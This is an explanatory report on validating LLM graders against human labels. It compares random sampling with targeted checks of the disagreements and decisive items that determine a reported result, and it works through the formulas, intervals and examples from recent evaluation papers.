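# Validating an LLM grader by checking the disagreements that decide the result

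## What it means to validate an LLM grader

An evaluation gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks and then scores its answers. The scorer may be a person, a short program that compares each answer with a stored one, or a second language model that follows written marking instructions. A language model used this way is called an LLM grader, LLM judge, or autorater. Validating a grader means comparing some of its marks with the marks people give the same answers.

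Scoring programs are fast and cheap but rigid. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark whose scoring program penalised "96.12" because it did not exactly match "96.124991…". Human graders handle such variation easily, but they are slow, and RAND, an American research organisation, lists the cost of human grading among the bottlenecks in evaluating open-ended tasks. A language model can read a free-form answer and costs far less than an expert.

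The grader usually receives the question, the answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria that a good answer meets). It returns a verdict, which in most of this report is "correct" or "incorrect". Software then counts the verdicts. If the grader marks 620 of 1,000 answers "correct", the published score is 62%, and quite possibly nobody has read any of the answers.

Some of those verdicts will be wrong, and the share varies a great deal from task to task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found 13 studies that compared graders with human experts. Agreement rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. A team that sets up a grader for a new task can't know in advance how often it will agree with experts, so people mark some of the answers themselves. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,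 Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to validate a grader against human judgements "on a representative sample".

The mark that a person gives an answer is its human label, and the definitions below treat that label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this assumes people either never disagree about an answer or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand.

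### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and kappa

A small real example is enough to define the usual measures. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, studied systems in which one language model combines candidate answers from several others. A string-matching program and then an LLM grader scored the results. Two people labelled 60 of the graded answers without seeing the verdicts, and eight disagreements between them went to adjudication. The final labels compare with the verdicts like this:

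| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: correct | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Verdict: incorrect | 10 | 34 | 44 |
| Total | 26 | 34 | 60 |

Grader accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label, which is (16 + 34) / 60, or 83.3%. Sensitivity is the share of answers people call correct that the grader also marks correct, which is 16 / 26, or 61.5%. Specificity is the share of answers people call incorrect that the grader also marks incorrect, which is 34 / 34, or 100%.

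The accuracy figure doesn't show that all ten errors were in the same direction. The grader accepted no bad answers but rejected ten good ones, which gave the right answer in other words, under another name or in different units. It would report a score of 26.7% on these 60 answers, where people would report 43.3%. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, was also too strict, though less so. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Other graders tend to be too lenient. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the more common error was to give credit that the human reviewers withheld.

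Sensitivity and specificity together fix how far a score will drift. If θ is the share of answers that are truly correct, then the share that the grader marks correct will on average be

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Lee and colleagues work with a grader that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Under the formula, a system with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. The grader overestimates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates those above it.

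Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects raw agreement for luck. Two scorers who both say "incorrect" most of the time will often coincide even if neither reads the answers. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

pₑ is the product of the two scorers' rates of "correct" labels plus the product of their rates of "incorrect" labels. For the table above, pₑ is (16/60 × 26/60) + (44/60 × 34/60) = 0.531, and κ is about 0.64. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

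Two graders with similar raw agreement can have different kappas (κ), because κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write bug-finding tools, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.7% of judgements. Chance agreement was 0.506, so κ was 0.852. The *BLUEX v2* grader matched one of its human reviewers on 89.5% of marks, but κ was only 0.69. This implies that chance agreement was about 0.66, which means that one of the two marks was much more common than the other.

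### Two questions that a check can answer

All of these figures concern how often the grader is right over some stated population of answers. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), the developers of a brain-imaging analysis platform checked a random 20% of their graded results by hand and confirmed 261 of 272 verdicts, or 96%. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the same question into a formal test. At least three people label a random 50 to 100 examples, and the test checks whether the model matches the group's judgement well enough to stand in for a human annotator on that task.

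The other, narrower question is whether a particular reported result, such as system A beating system B, would still hold if every wrong verdict by the grader were corrected. A good answer to the general question does not settle this one.

A mediocre grader can still rank two systems correctly if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. With the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 used above, the formula gives a measured gap between A and B equal to the true gap multiplied by 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, so a true lead of ten points appears as six. On average, the order stays right for any such grader whose sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one.

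Suppose a grader is 97% accurate and scores system A 10 questions ahead of system B out of 1,000. The grader has made about 30 errors on each system. If A received 20 undeserved passes and 10 undeserved fails, while B received 10 undeserved passes and 20 undeserved fails, then B is actually ahead by 10. Errors threaten a comparison when they favor one system over the other, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that imbalance.

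Donghwan Kim's study shows the problem. With the original set of candidate answers, accuracy on 200 questions was 6.3 points lower when the combining model saw one candidate answer three times than when it saw that answer once beside two empty slots. If the grader's sensitivity across the study is anywhere near 61.5%, a nine- or ten-point difference in sensitivity between the two conditions would be enough to produce the whole effect. Kim acknowledges that the 60 labels cannot rule out grader errors that differ between these conditions, and leaves the main estimates uncorrected. That seems right, because 60 labels spread over the whole study give only a rough idea of how the grader performs overall, and few of them bear on this comparison.

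### Decisive items

An item is decisive if changing the grader's verdict on it would change the reported result. Which items are decisive depends on the kind of result, and three kinds cover most of what evaluators publish.

In the simplest case, two scorers mark the same answers and the reported result depends on the difference between their scores. A team may need to decide which score to believe when a string-matching program and an LLM grader score the same system differently. Or the scorers themselves may be under test. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares a very cheap commercial grader called JEV with the much more expensive GPT-6. In a subset of 990 judgements, there were 108 where exactly one of the two graders matched the benchmark's label, and people reviewed all 108. Where the two graders gave the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so a human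 label cannot change the difference between their scores (the formula comes with the case for targeted checking). The paper also recalculates each grader's accuracy using the human labels, and presents the corrected figures as a test of how much the result changes, not as a new measurement of accuracy.

Survey statisticians call a group of items a stratum if it is defined before anyone labels the items, using something already known about each one. The disagreement stratum contains the items on which two scorers give different verdicts, and the agreement stratum contains the rest. When the result is a comparison of the two scorers, the decisive items are by definition the disagreement stratum.

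Evaluators more often have one grader and two systems. Suppose both systems answer the same 1,000 questions. The grader passes only A on 70 of them, passes only B on 50, and gives both the same mark on the remaining 880. A's lead of 20 questions comes entirely from the 120 with different marks, so those are the natural ones to check. The different marks are not disagreements between scorers, though, because one grader gave them both. They belong to different answers and may both be right. "Decisive" therefore has a looser meaning here, referring to the questions that make up the reported lead. An error on one of the other 880 can still change that lead. If the grader passed both systems on a question but B's answer was wrong, correcting the mark increases A's lead by one.

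The remaining case involves a cut-off. Anthropic's guide describes tasks on which the combined scores of several graders must reach a threshold. If an answer needs to meet four criteria out of five and meets exactly four, each of those four marks is decisive. If it meets all five, no single mark is. Similarly, if a system needs 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions and gets exactly 160 passes, it would fail if any one of them were overturned, whereas a system with 171 passes would still succeed if eleven were overturned.

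A majority vote also has a cut-off. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses three models (Gemini, Qwen and Kimi) to rate chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Each model rates each reply against clinical criteria, and the majority decides. Changing one model's mark can't reverse a unanimous vote, but it reverses a two-to-one vote if that model is in the majority. If Gemini and Qwen agree and Kimi dissents, the item is in the agreement stratum for Gemini and Qwen, even though changing either of their marks would reverse the result.

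So except when comparing two scorers, disagreement is at best a clue to which items decide the result. It also misses the errors that graders share. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two graders agreed with each other on 96.3% of answers, but each agreed with the human consensus on only about 91% of an audited sample, so many of their errors must be on the same answers. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a multilingual riddle benchmark, reports that about two-thirds of its graders' errors were shared.

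### Samples and weights

People can rarely label every item, so they have to choose which ones to label. In a simple random sample, every set of items of the given size is equally likely to be drawn. Each labelled item then stands for the same number of items in the population. This number is the item's sampling weight, which equals one divided by its chance of selection. The brain-imaging team labelled one result in five, so each label stands for five results.

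Other designs are more likely to select some items than others. Suppose two scorers disagree on 100 of 1,000 graded answers. A simple random sample of 200 will include about 20 of the disputed answers, and every label will have a weight of 5. A team could instead label all 100 disputed answers, each with a weight of 1, and 100 random answers from the 900 on which the scorers agree, each with a weight of 9. This design also uses 200 labels but includes about five times as many disputed answers. Computing the grader's accuracy from it without the weights will give a biased figure.

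Donghwan Kim's 60 labels need the same caution. They cover twelve answers from each of five groups, regardless of group size, so the 83.3% describes only those 60 answers. Estimating the figure for the whole study would require knowing how many answers each group held and weighting the labels accordingly.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim (2026) treats validation as a two-stage survey. The grader marks every item, and people then label a subset drawn using selection probabilities that the investigator sets and therefore knows. According to Kim, researchers commonly label a convenience sample instead and report an agreement figure, and they seldom justify the number of labels.

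The number of human labels is usually small. *BLUEX v2* bases its agreement figures on 200 marks, which is roughly what a team can afford when labelling takes care or expertise. A team with a few thousand graded answers, a result it wants to publish, and money for 200 human labels has to choose which of the grader's verdicts people should check.

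## The case for a random sample of grades

The usual choice is to draw the answers at random. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) describe random selection as the de facto method for checking graders, even though they propose an alternative that they say needs fewer labels. Their description may overstate how common random sampling is, given what Jane Paik Kim wrote about convenience samples, but many recent papers do use it.

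*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about large engineering drawings, is a good example. Three language models mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and the majority decides. To check the majority's verdicts, the team used a fixed random seed to draw 90 answers regardless of verdict, 30 each from mechanical, architectural and transportation drawings. A human reviewer marked them without seeing which model had written each answer, how the three graders had voted or what the majority had decided. The reviewer's mark matched the majority's verdict on 86 of the 90 answers (95.6%, κ = 0.90).

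Because of the quotas, this isn't quite a simple random sample. The three subjects have 174, 75 and 128 questions, so an architectural answer was more likely to be selected than a mechanical one. Weighting each subject's agreement rate by its number of questions gives 95.1%, so the quotas make little difference. A more important limit is that the reviewer used the same reference answers as the graders, so the check can't catch a mistake in a reference answer.

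### Why draw at random

Suppose a grader has marked a few thousand answers, and a share P of its verdicts would match the human labels if people labelled everything. A team labels a simple random sample and finds that a share p matches. In any one sample, p may be above or below P, but its average over all the samples the team could have drawn is exactly P, so p is an unbiased estimate. The team doesn't need sampling weights or to guess beforehand where the grader goes wrong.

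Labels from a random sample also remain useful for questions that nobody had in mind at the start. *CheckerBench* reports six batches of 100 labelled judgements, with no quotas for model or outcome, and gives the counts behind its agreement figures. Two of the batches have 92 matches each. In one, the grader wrongly said yes three times and wrongly said no five times, which gives a sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 89.3%. In the other, it wrongly said yes five times and no three times, and the figures are 95.6% and 84.4%. The team also recorded which model produced each item, so it could later check whether the grader favours one of them. Labels chosen to settle a single comparison are harder to reuse. If a team later compares a different pair of systems or moves a pass mark, different items decide the result, and many of the old labels will be on items that no longer affect it.

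Random selection also leaves researchers less room to pick a flattering number. In the LED-BENCH sample, the reviewer agreed with 97.2% of the unanimous verdicts and 89.5% of those decided by two votes to one. A team that chose its stratum after seeing the data could publish either figure as "agreement with human judgement". Researchers who enrich their samples seem aware of this problem. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-written scenarios about policy risks, used a language model to sort written responses into two classes, one of them rare. The researchers labelled 100 random responses and another 100 that included extra examples of the rare class. They reported agreement on the random 100 separately, because selecting by the model's own label can inflate agreement.

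Checking only disagreements also misses the errors that every scorer shares. The LED-BENCH reviewer disagreed with four verdicts, two of which were unanimous, so a check confined to the 19 split votes would have missed half of the errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a larger test. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human labels on each pair served as the right answer. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and on 29 of those they were all wrong, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. No sample of disagreements would include any of these 29 pairs, but a random sample of 100 pairs would include about three.

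Kohli's models are old, but newer graders share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM graders 84 items that a cheaper type of grader had got wrong with high confidence. The LLM graders repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, while the paper's baseline predicted about 121. Not all of the items were borderline, since twelve came from a medical benchmark and the physicians had been unanimous on all twelve.

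### How precise the estimate is

The standard error of a proportion p from a simple random sample of n labels is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 92 matches in 100 labels, as in the two CheckerBench batches, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 92%, or 86.7% to 97.3%. To halve its width, the team needs four times as many labels. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. If the 100 labels came from only 1,000 answers, the standard error would shrink by about 5%.

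This textbook interval behaves badly when p is close to 0 or 1, where good graders tend to be. With 100 matches in 100 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which gives 85.0% to 95.9% for 92 in 100, and 89.1% to 98.3% for the LED-BENCH result. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on making the evidence behind AI output visible, uses Wilson intervals throughout and gives a useful extreme case. Zero successes in 15 trials still leaves an upper limit of 20.4%. The paper also warns that an interval does not show that the sample was representative. It covers the luck of a random draw, and nothing else. If a team labels whichever 100 answers were easiest to get, the formula will still return 85.0% to 95.9%, but the range means very little.

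### What counts as good enough

An agreement rate is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a study of whether models recognise unsolvable mathematics problems, two authors labelled 100 randomly chosen reasoning traces. The grader's κ was 0.94 with each author, and the two authors' κ with each other was 0.96, so the grader agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

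The task was harder in So (2026), *The Profit Alignment Problem*, which tests whether an instruction to maximise profit makes models more likely to dismiss ambiguous safety warnings. Three LLM graders sorted 3,600 outputs into conservative, neutral and permissive. Two people labelled a random sample of 100, balanced across the experimental conditions and scenarios. The paper doesn't say whether they could see the graders' marks. The panel agreed with one annotator on 76% of outputs and with the other on 90%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 76%, so the panel matched the first annotator about as often as the second annotator did.

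The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues rests on this kind of comparison. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one of the human annotators. For each item, compare the model's label with those of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the label of the person set aside. Whichever matches more of the remaining annotators wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
2. Let f be the share of items that the model wins or ties, and h the share that the person wins or ties. Test whether f is significantly greater than h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the model is cheaper. The recommended values are 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
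3. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of the annotators, it passes, and researchers may use it in their place.

The test assumes a random sample of items. It needs at least 30 and usually 50 to 100, but the 0.1 allowance often raises this to as many as 150. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor with several of the same authors, points out that the original also requires the same people to label every item, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. The new version repeatedly resamples the items, takes three human labels for each, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of less accurate ones. It still needs a representative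 set of items.

Researchers already use the original test to approve graders. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) used it to check automatic marking of student work in economics and medicine. On 90 of 103 marking criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This is a best-case figure, since only 42% of all the combinations passed.

### Too few labels where the result is decided

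If a share d of the items is decisive, a random sample of n labeled items contains n × d decisive ones on average. With 5% decisive and 100 labels, the average is five. A grader could agree with people on 95 of the 100 answers in such a sample and be wrong on all five decisive items. Some samples contain even fewer decisive items, and about one in eight will have two or fewer.

Even if the grader were right on all five of those items, we would still know little about its error rate on decisive items, because the Wilson interval would extend up to 43%.

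Passing the alternative annotator test does not rule this out. Suppose three people agree with one another on all 100 items, and the grader matches them on 95 but is wrong on the five decisive ones. Against each person, h is 1 and f is 0.95. Even with ε at 0.1, the strictest of the recommended values, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.1) / 0.0219 = −2.28, and the p-value is about 0.012. The correction for three tests requires 0.027 or less, so the grader wins all three comparisons and passes the test.

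Calderon and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw. In one of their datasets, 89% of summaries deserve the top mark for consistency, so a model that gave every summary the top mark would pass their test. Their remedy is to give more weight to items with rare labels. This helps when the items that decide the result have rare labels, but when two systems are close, those items can be a mixture of ordinary passes and fails.

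*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in practice. The study examined whether language models can replace people in vetting BLiMP, a test of English grammar made of paired sentences. By human judgement, 5.5% of the pairs should be flagged. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly better than a panel of five people, but a model that never flagged anything would have agreed on 94.5%. The models found only 9% to 20% of the pairs that needed flagging, while a single person found 47%.

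Comparisons between systems have the same weakness. On LED-BENCH, GPT-5.6 Luna scores 47.26% and Qwen3.8-Max 46.82%. The 90 labels cover 11 models, about eight each, which is too few to show whether the graders marked one of these two slightly more leniently. The labels in So's experiment are also sparse, with 100 spread over three conditions, or about 33 each. If agreement is around 80%, its standard error within one condition is about seven points, about as large as the headline effect, a rise of 6.8 percentage points in permissive judgements. However, in a separate test for one possible source of bias, So had the graders mark every output again with the model's reasoning hidden, and the effect barely changed.

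The obvious reply is to draw a bigger random sample, which works and keeps all the advantages of random selection. It also doesn't require anyone to identify the decisive items in advance. This matters for a leaderboard because eleven models make 55 pairs, each with its own decisive items, and the same large sample can be used for every pair.

A random sample can be expensive because most of its labels may go to answers that don't decide the result. To expect m decisive items in the sample, a team needs m / d labels, where d is the share of items that are decisive. If 5% are decisive, 100 decisive labels require 2,000 labels in total. A benchmark with 1,000 answers would have 50 decisive ones, and a team would have to label 900 answers to expect 45 of them. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists. At $500 an hour and six minutes per answer, a label costs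 $50, so 100 labels cost $5,000 and 2,000 cost $100,000. Of the $100,000, $95,000 goes to labeling answers outside the decisive 5%. Those extra labels tighten the estimate of overall accuracy, to about 1.2 points either way for a grader that is 92% accurate.

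## The case for checking the items that decide the result

When two graders have marked the same answers, the $95,000 of labels outside the decisive 5% contribute nothing to the comparison between them, so they are not worth buying for that purpose. A few lines of algebra show why.

### Why agreements cancel

Suppose a team wants to know which of two graders is more accurate, and both graders mark the same answers "correct" or "incorrect". Let d be the share of answers on which their verdicts differ, and let p be the share of those disputed answers on which the first grader matches the human label.

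Where the graders agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the item drops out of the difference. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible marks. The first grader is alone in being right on a share dp of all answers, and the second on a share d(1 − p). The difference in accuracy, Δ, is therefore

Δ = dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1).

If two graders disagree on 200 of 1,000 answers, d is 0.2. If people side with the first grader on 110 of those 200, p is 0.55 and Δ is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the first grader is two percentage points more accurate. This figure has no sampling error because the team has labelled every answer that could affect it.

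The 200 labels aren't enough to calculate either grader's accuracy. The accuracies are 91% and 89% if all 800 agreements are right, but 71% and 69% if 200 of them are wrong. Some researchers estimate accuracy by counting every agreement as right. This practice, called discrepant analysis, biases the accuracy figures and is covered in a later section.

Errors that the graders share do no harm here, though they are a serious objection to checking only disagreements when the aim is to measure accuracy. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on the same 29 of 1,000 sentence pairs, which lowers every model's accuracy by 2.9 points and doesn't change the gaps between them.

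The formula also limits how large Δ can be before anyone has labelled any answers. Since p lies between 0 and 1, Δ must lie between −d and d. Two graders that disagree on 3% of answers therefore differ in accuracy by at most three points, and a team that would accept a three-point loss to use the cheaper one can skip the labelling.

With more than two possible marks, both graders can be wrong on a disputed item by giving different wrong marks. Items on which they agree still cancel, so the difference is d(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of disputed items that each grader gets right.

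### How much the labels are worth

Often there are too many disagreements to label them all, so the team has to sample. To compare the two ways of sampling, give each answer a value of +1 if only the first grader is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is Δ. Their squares are 1 on every disagreement and 0 everywhere else, so the average square is d, and the variance of a single value is d − Δ². For a simple random sample of n answers, the variance of the estimated difference is

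(d − Δ²) / n.

Now suppose that all n labels go to randomly chosen disagreements. The team already knows d, because both graders have marked everything and software can count the mismatches. Only p is uncertain, and its estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Since Δ = d(2p − 1), an error in p produces an error 2d times as large in Δ, and the variance is 4d²p(1 − p)/n. Because 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (2p − 1)², this simplifies to

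(d² − Δ²) / n.

When the graders are nearly tied, Δ² is negligible and the two variances are d/n and d²/n. Random sampling then needs 1/d times as many labels for the same precision.

Suppose d = 0.2 and a team can label 200 answers from a large pool. A random sample gives a standard error of √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points, and a 95% interval of about ±6.2 points. Labeling 200 disagreements instead gives a standard error of √(0.04/200), or 1.4 points, and an interval of about ±2.8 points. A random sample would need 1,000 labels, five times as many, to match that precision.

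The advantage looks even larger when the graders are further apart. If Δ is 0.1, the variances are 0.19/n for the random sample and 0.03/n for the sample of disagreements, a ratio of more than six. Part of that difference comes from analysing the random sample inefficiently. A team can instead estimate p from the disagreements in its random sample and multiply by the known d. It then needs five times as many labels as a team that checks only disagreements, whatever the value of Δ, because only one in five of its labels lands on a disagreement.

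### Active comparison

Machine learning researchers worked out a more general version of this well before language models became graders. In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012) considered a choice between two prediction models, such as an old spam filter and its proposed replacement, when unlabelled data is plentiful and every label costs money. Their results also apply to graders, because a grader is a model that predicts the human label.

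Their method draws some items with a higher probability than others and corrects for this with sampling weights. Their main result is the set of chances that makes a statistical test most likely to detect a real difference. An item should be drawn with a probability proportional to

√E[(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − Δ)²],

where ℓ₁ is 1 if the first model is wrong about the item and 0 if it is right, ℓ₂ is the same for the second model, and Δ is now the difference in their error rates. The expectation E averages over the labels that the item might turn out to have.

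If the models agree on an item, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ is zero and the expression equals the size of Δ. If they disagree, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ is +1 or −1 and the expression is close to 1. With a two-point difference, an item the models disagree on is therefore about 50 times as likely to be drawn as one they agree on. In the example with 800 agreements and 200 disagreements, about 7% of the labels would go to agreements.

Although agreements cancel, that 7% is still needed because the estimate divides by the sum of the sampling weights, so the frequency of disagreements has to be estimated from the sample. A team that has already run both graders on every answer can count the disagreements and doesn't need those labels.

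Nobody knows Δ or the chances of each label in advance, so Sawade and colleagues guess them by averaging the probabilities that the two models assign to each label. A bad guess wastes labels, but the weighted estimate still converges to the right value as the sample grows. If the models give no probabilities, the team can treat every unknown label as a coin toss. The guessed difference is then zero, agreements get no weight, and the method becomes a random draw from the disagreements.

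Sawade and colleagues tested the method on spam filtering, object recognition and two tasks that involve predicting a number, repeating each evaluation 5,000 times. To choose the better of two models, the method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than a random sample. The simple version, which draws only from disagreements, did almost as well. They note that for classifiers the simple version cuts the labelling effort to a fraction d, the same result as above, so we would expect a 90% reduction if two classifiers disagreed on a tenth of the items.

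A method that looks for differences might find some where there are none. A test on the numerical tasks randomly swapped the two models' predictions so that neither was really better. The rate of false alarms stayed at or below the level the significance test allows.

When there are more than two candidate graders, each pair has its own disagreements. Sawade and colleagues average the sampling probabilities over all the pairs, which saved about 70% of labels in a comparison of 13 object recognisers. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method that needs only the models' final answers. It tracks the probability that each candidate is the best. After every label, it multiplies that probability by 1 − ε for candidates that were right and by ε for those that were wrong, where ε is a chosen error rate, and then rescales the probabilities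 to add up to one. It then picks the item whose label is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Items that every candidate answers the same way come last, because their labels multiply all the probabilities by the same factor, which changes nothing after rescaling.

Across 16 datasets and more than 1,500 models, this method found the best model with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest rival. For finding a model within one point of the best, the largest reduction was 72%. Finding a top model is also a narrower aim than measuring every gap on a leaderboard.

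### Minimal test collections

People who evaluate search engines faced this problem even earlier. To compare two engines, assessors have to judge which documents are relevant to each query, but a large collection has too many to judge them all. The usual solution was pooling, in which assessors judge only the top 100 or so documents returned by each engine. Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman (2006), in *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, instead looked for the smallest set of judgements that would establish which engine is better.

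Their measure of quality was average precision. At the rank of each relevant document, take the share of documents up to that point that are relevant, and average these shares. This can be rewritten as a sum over pairs of relevant documents, with each document also paired with itself, so the difference between two engines becomes

(1/R) × Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Here R is the number of relevant documents, and xᵢ is 1 if document i is relevant and 0 if not. The coefficient cᵢⱼ is one divided by the rank of the lower-placed document of the pair in the first engine's list, minus the same quantity for the second engine's list. It depends only on the ranks, so all the coefficients are known before anyone judges a document.

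A document that one engine ranks first and the other second has a coefficient of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 when paired with itself. The coefficient is about 0.0004 for a document at ranks 50 and 51, and zero for one that both engines give the same rank. The cancellation is less complete than with two graders, because a document with equal ranks can still affect the difference through its pairs with other documents. The same principle applies, though, and the algorithm always selects for judgement the document that could change the difference most.

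The result is certain once one engine's lead on the judged documents is larger than any gain the other could make from the unjudged ones. Reaching certainty takes many judgements, so in practice the algorithm treats each unjudged document as having a 50% chance of being relevant, calculates the probability that the leading engine would still lead if every document were judged, and stops when that probability reaches 95%.

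The team tried this with eight search systems and 60 new queries. Six annotators made 2,200 judgements in two and a half hours, while pooling to a depth of 100 would have required 18,537. The final ranking matched the one from 200 older queries with full judgements, except that the two weakest systems, which scored 0.162 and 0.158, swapped places. By the team's account, the systems were in the right order after 250 judgements, when the estimated confidence was still 71%. It reached 90% after 1,000 judgements and 96% at the end. These figures depend on the 50% assumption, which looks too high because only 38.5% of the judged documents were relevant, even though the algorithm tends to choose documents near the top of the lists.

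In simulations with existing judgements, separating two result lists usually took fewer than 25 judgements when their average precision differed by more than 0.25, but the number rose steeply as the difference approached zero.

The same paper also addresses the complaint that targeted labels are hard to reuse for a new system. Carterette and colleagues removed each of eight systems in turn, let the algorithm choose judgements using the other seven, and then used those judgements to rank all eight. The removed system always took its correct place or swapped with a neighbour that was statistically indistinguishable from it. This is encouraging, although the eight search systems probably retrieve many of the same documents. Carterette and colleagues say only that reuse is reliable in some cases, and that it depends on how many of the new system's documents already have judgements.

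### Checking a sixth grader only where it votes

A recent study of LLM graders applied the idea to a panel. Lewis (2026), in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, compressed one software developer's conversations with an AI coding agent to about a tenth of their length and tested whether searches of the compressed text still found the right conversations. Five small language models graded each search result for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the most common grade won. The votes on 3,854 pairs of query and result divided as follows:

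| Votes for the most common grade | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Five of five | 366 |
| Four of five | 1,008 |
| Three of five | 1,739 |
| Two of five, so no majority | 741 |

Lewis had a stronger model, Claude Opus, grade the 741 pairs on which the other five graders had no majority, and focused the human checks on its grades. In a pilot, Opus matched 17 of 23 human grades. It had been marking results down because the displayed excerpt was cut short, even when the conversation was on the right topic. After a change to its instructions, it matched 22 of the 23. People then graded 85 of the 741 pairs. Opus matched 82 of these grades (96.5%) and was one grade off on each of the other three.

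Labeling only pairs on which Opus had voted was an efficient way to check whether to trust its votes. A random sample of 85 from all 3,854 pairs would have included only about 16 such pairs. If the 85 labeled pairs were a random draw from the 741 on which Opus voted, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 90% to 99%.

Lewis says that the check covers "the decisive stratum, not a random sample of all grades". The grades for the remaining 3,113 pairs are majority votes among five graders that agreed only slightly more than chance (κ = 0.175, on a version of kappa for several graders). Opus gave a higher grade than the small models' consensus on 68% of the 741 pairs and a lower one on 15%. Some of that gap comes from the rule that the lower grade wins a tie, but the small models may also have been too strict in general. If they were, many of their three-to-two majority grades are also too low, and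 the human labels on the 741 pairs can't show it.

Lewis is also not quite right that a sixth vote wouldn't affect the majority pairs. If three graders chose 2, two chose 1, and Opus also chose 1, the vote would be tied at three each, and the lower grade would win under the study's rule. So Opus's vote was decisive only in the 741 pairs because it didn't vote on any others.

Those pairs are also not necessarily the ones that decide the study's main finding. The headline measure depends on how high in the list the first result with a grade of 3 appears. It was 0.717 for the best search of compressed text and 0.745 for the best search of the originals. Changing a 2 to a 3 at the top of a list affects this measure even if four of the five graders agreed on the 2, whereas changing a 0 to a 1 has no effect even if the panel was split. A check aimed at the main finding would therefore have started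 with the 2s at the top of the lists.

### One grader, two systems

The cancellation works only if both verdicts are about the same answer. When one grader compares two systems, each question has two answers, and the grader may pass both when only one deserves to pass.

In the earlier example, a grader marked systems A and B on 1,000 questions, passing only A on 70 and only B on 50. Suppose it passed both on 600 and neither on 280. People check the 120 questions with different marks and confirm every verdict, so A's lead of 20 appears safe. But among the 600 joint passes, 5% of A's answers and 1% of B's are actually wrong:

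| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes given by the grader | 670 | 650 | 20 |
| Wrong answers among the joint passes | 30 | 6 | |
| Passes after correction | 640 | 644 | −4 |

The grader's errors on items it passed for both A and B hide a net difference of 24 items, or 2.4 points, and B is really ahead. If the grader made no other errors, 98.2% of its 2,000 verdicts are correct. The team would not discover the problem from that figure or from a perfect result on the disputed questions.

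Only the difference between the number of A's and B's wrong answers matters, not whether they fall on the same questions. With a lead of 20 and 600 joint passes, the order reverses if the leader's false-pass rate is higher than the other's by more than 20/600, or 3.3 percentage points. If the rates are equal, the errors cancel and checking the disputed questions is enough, but labels on those questions can't show whether the rates are equal.

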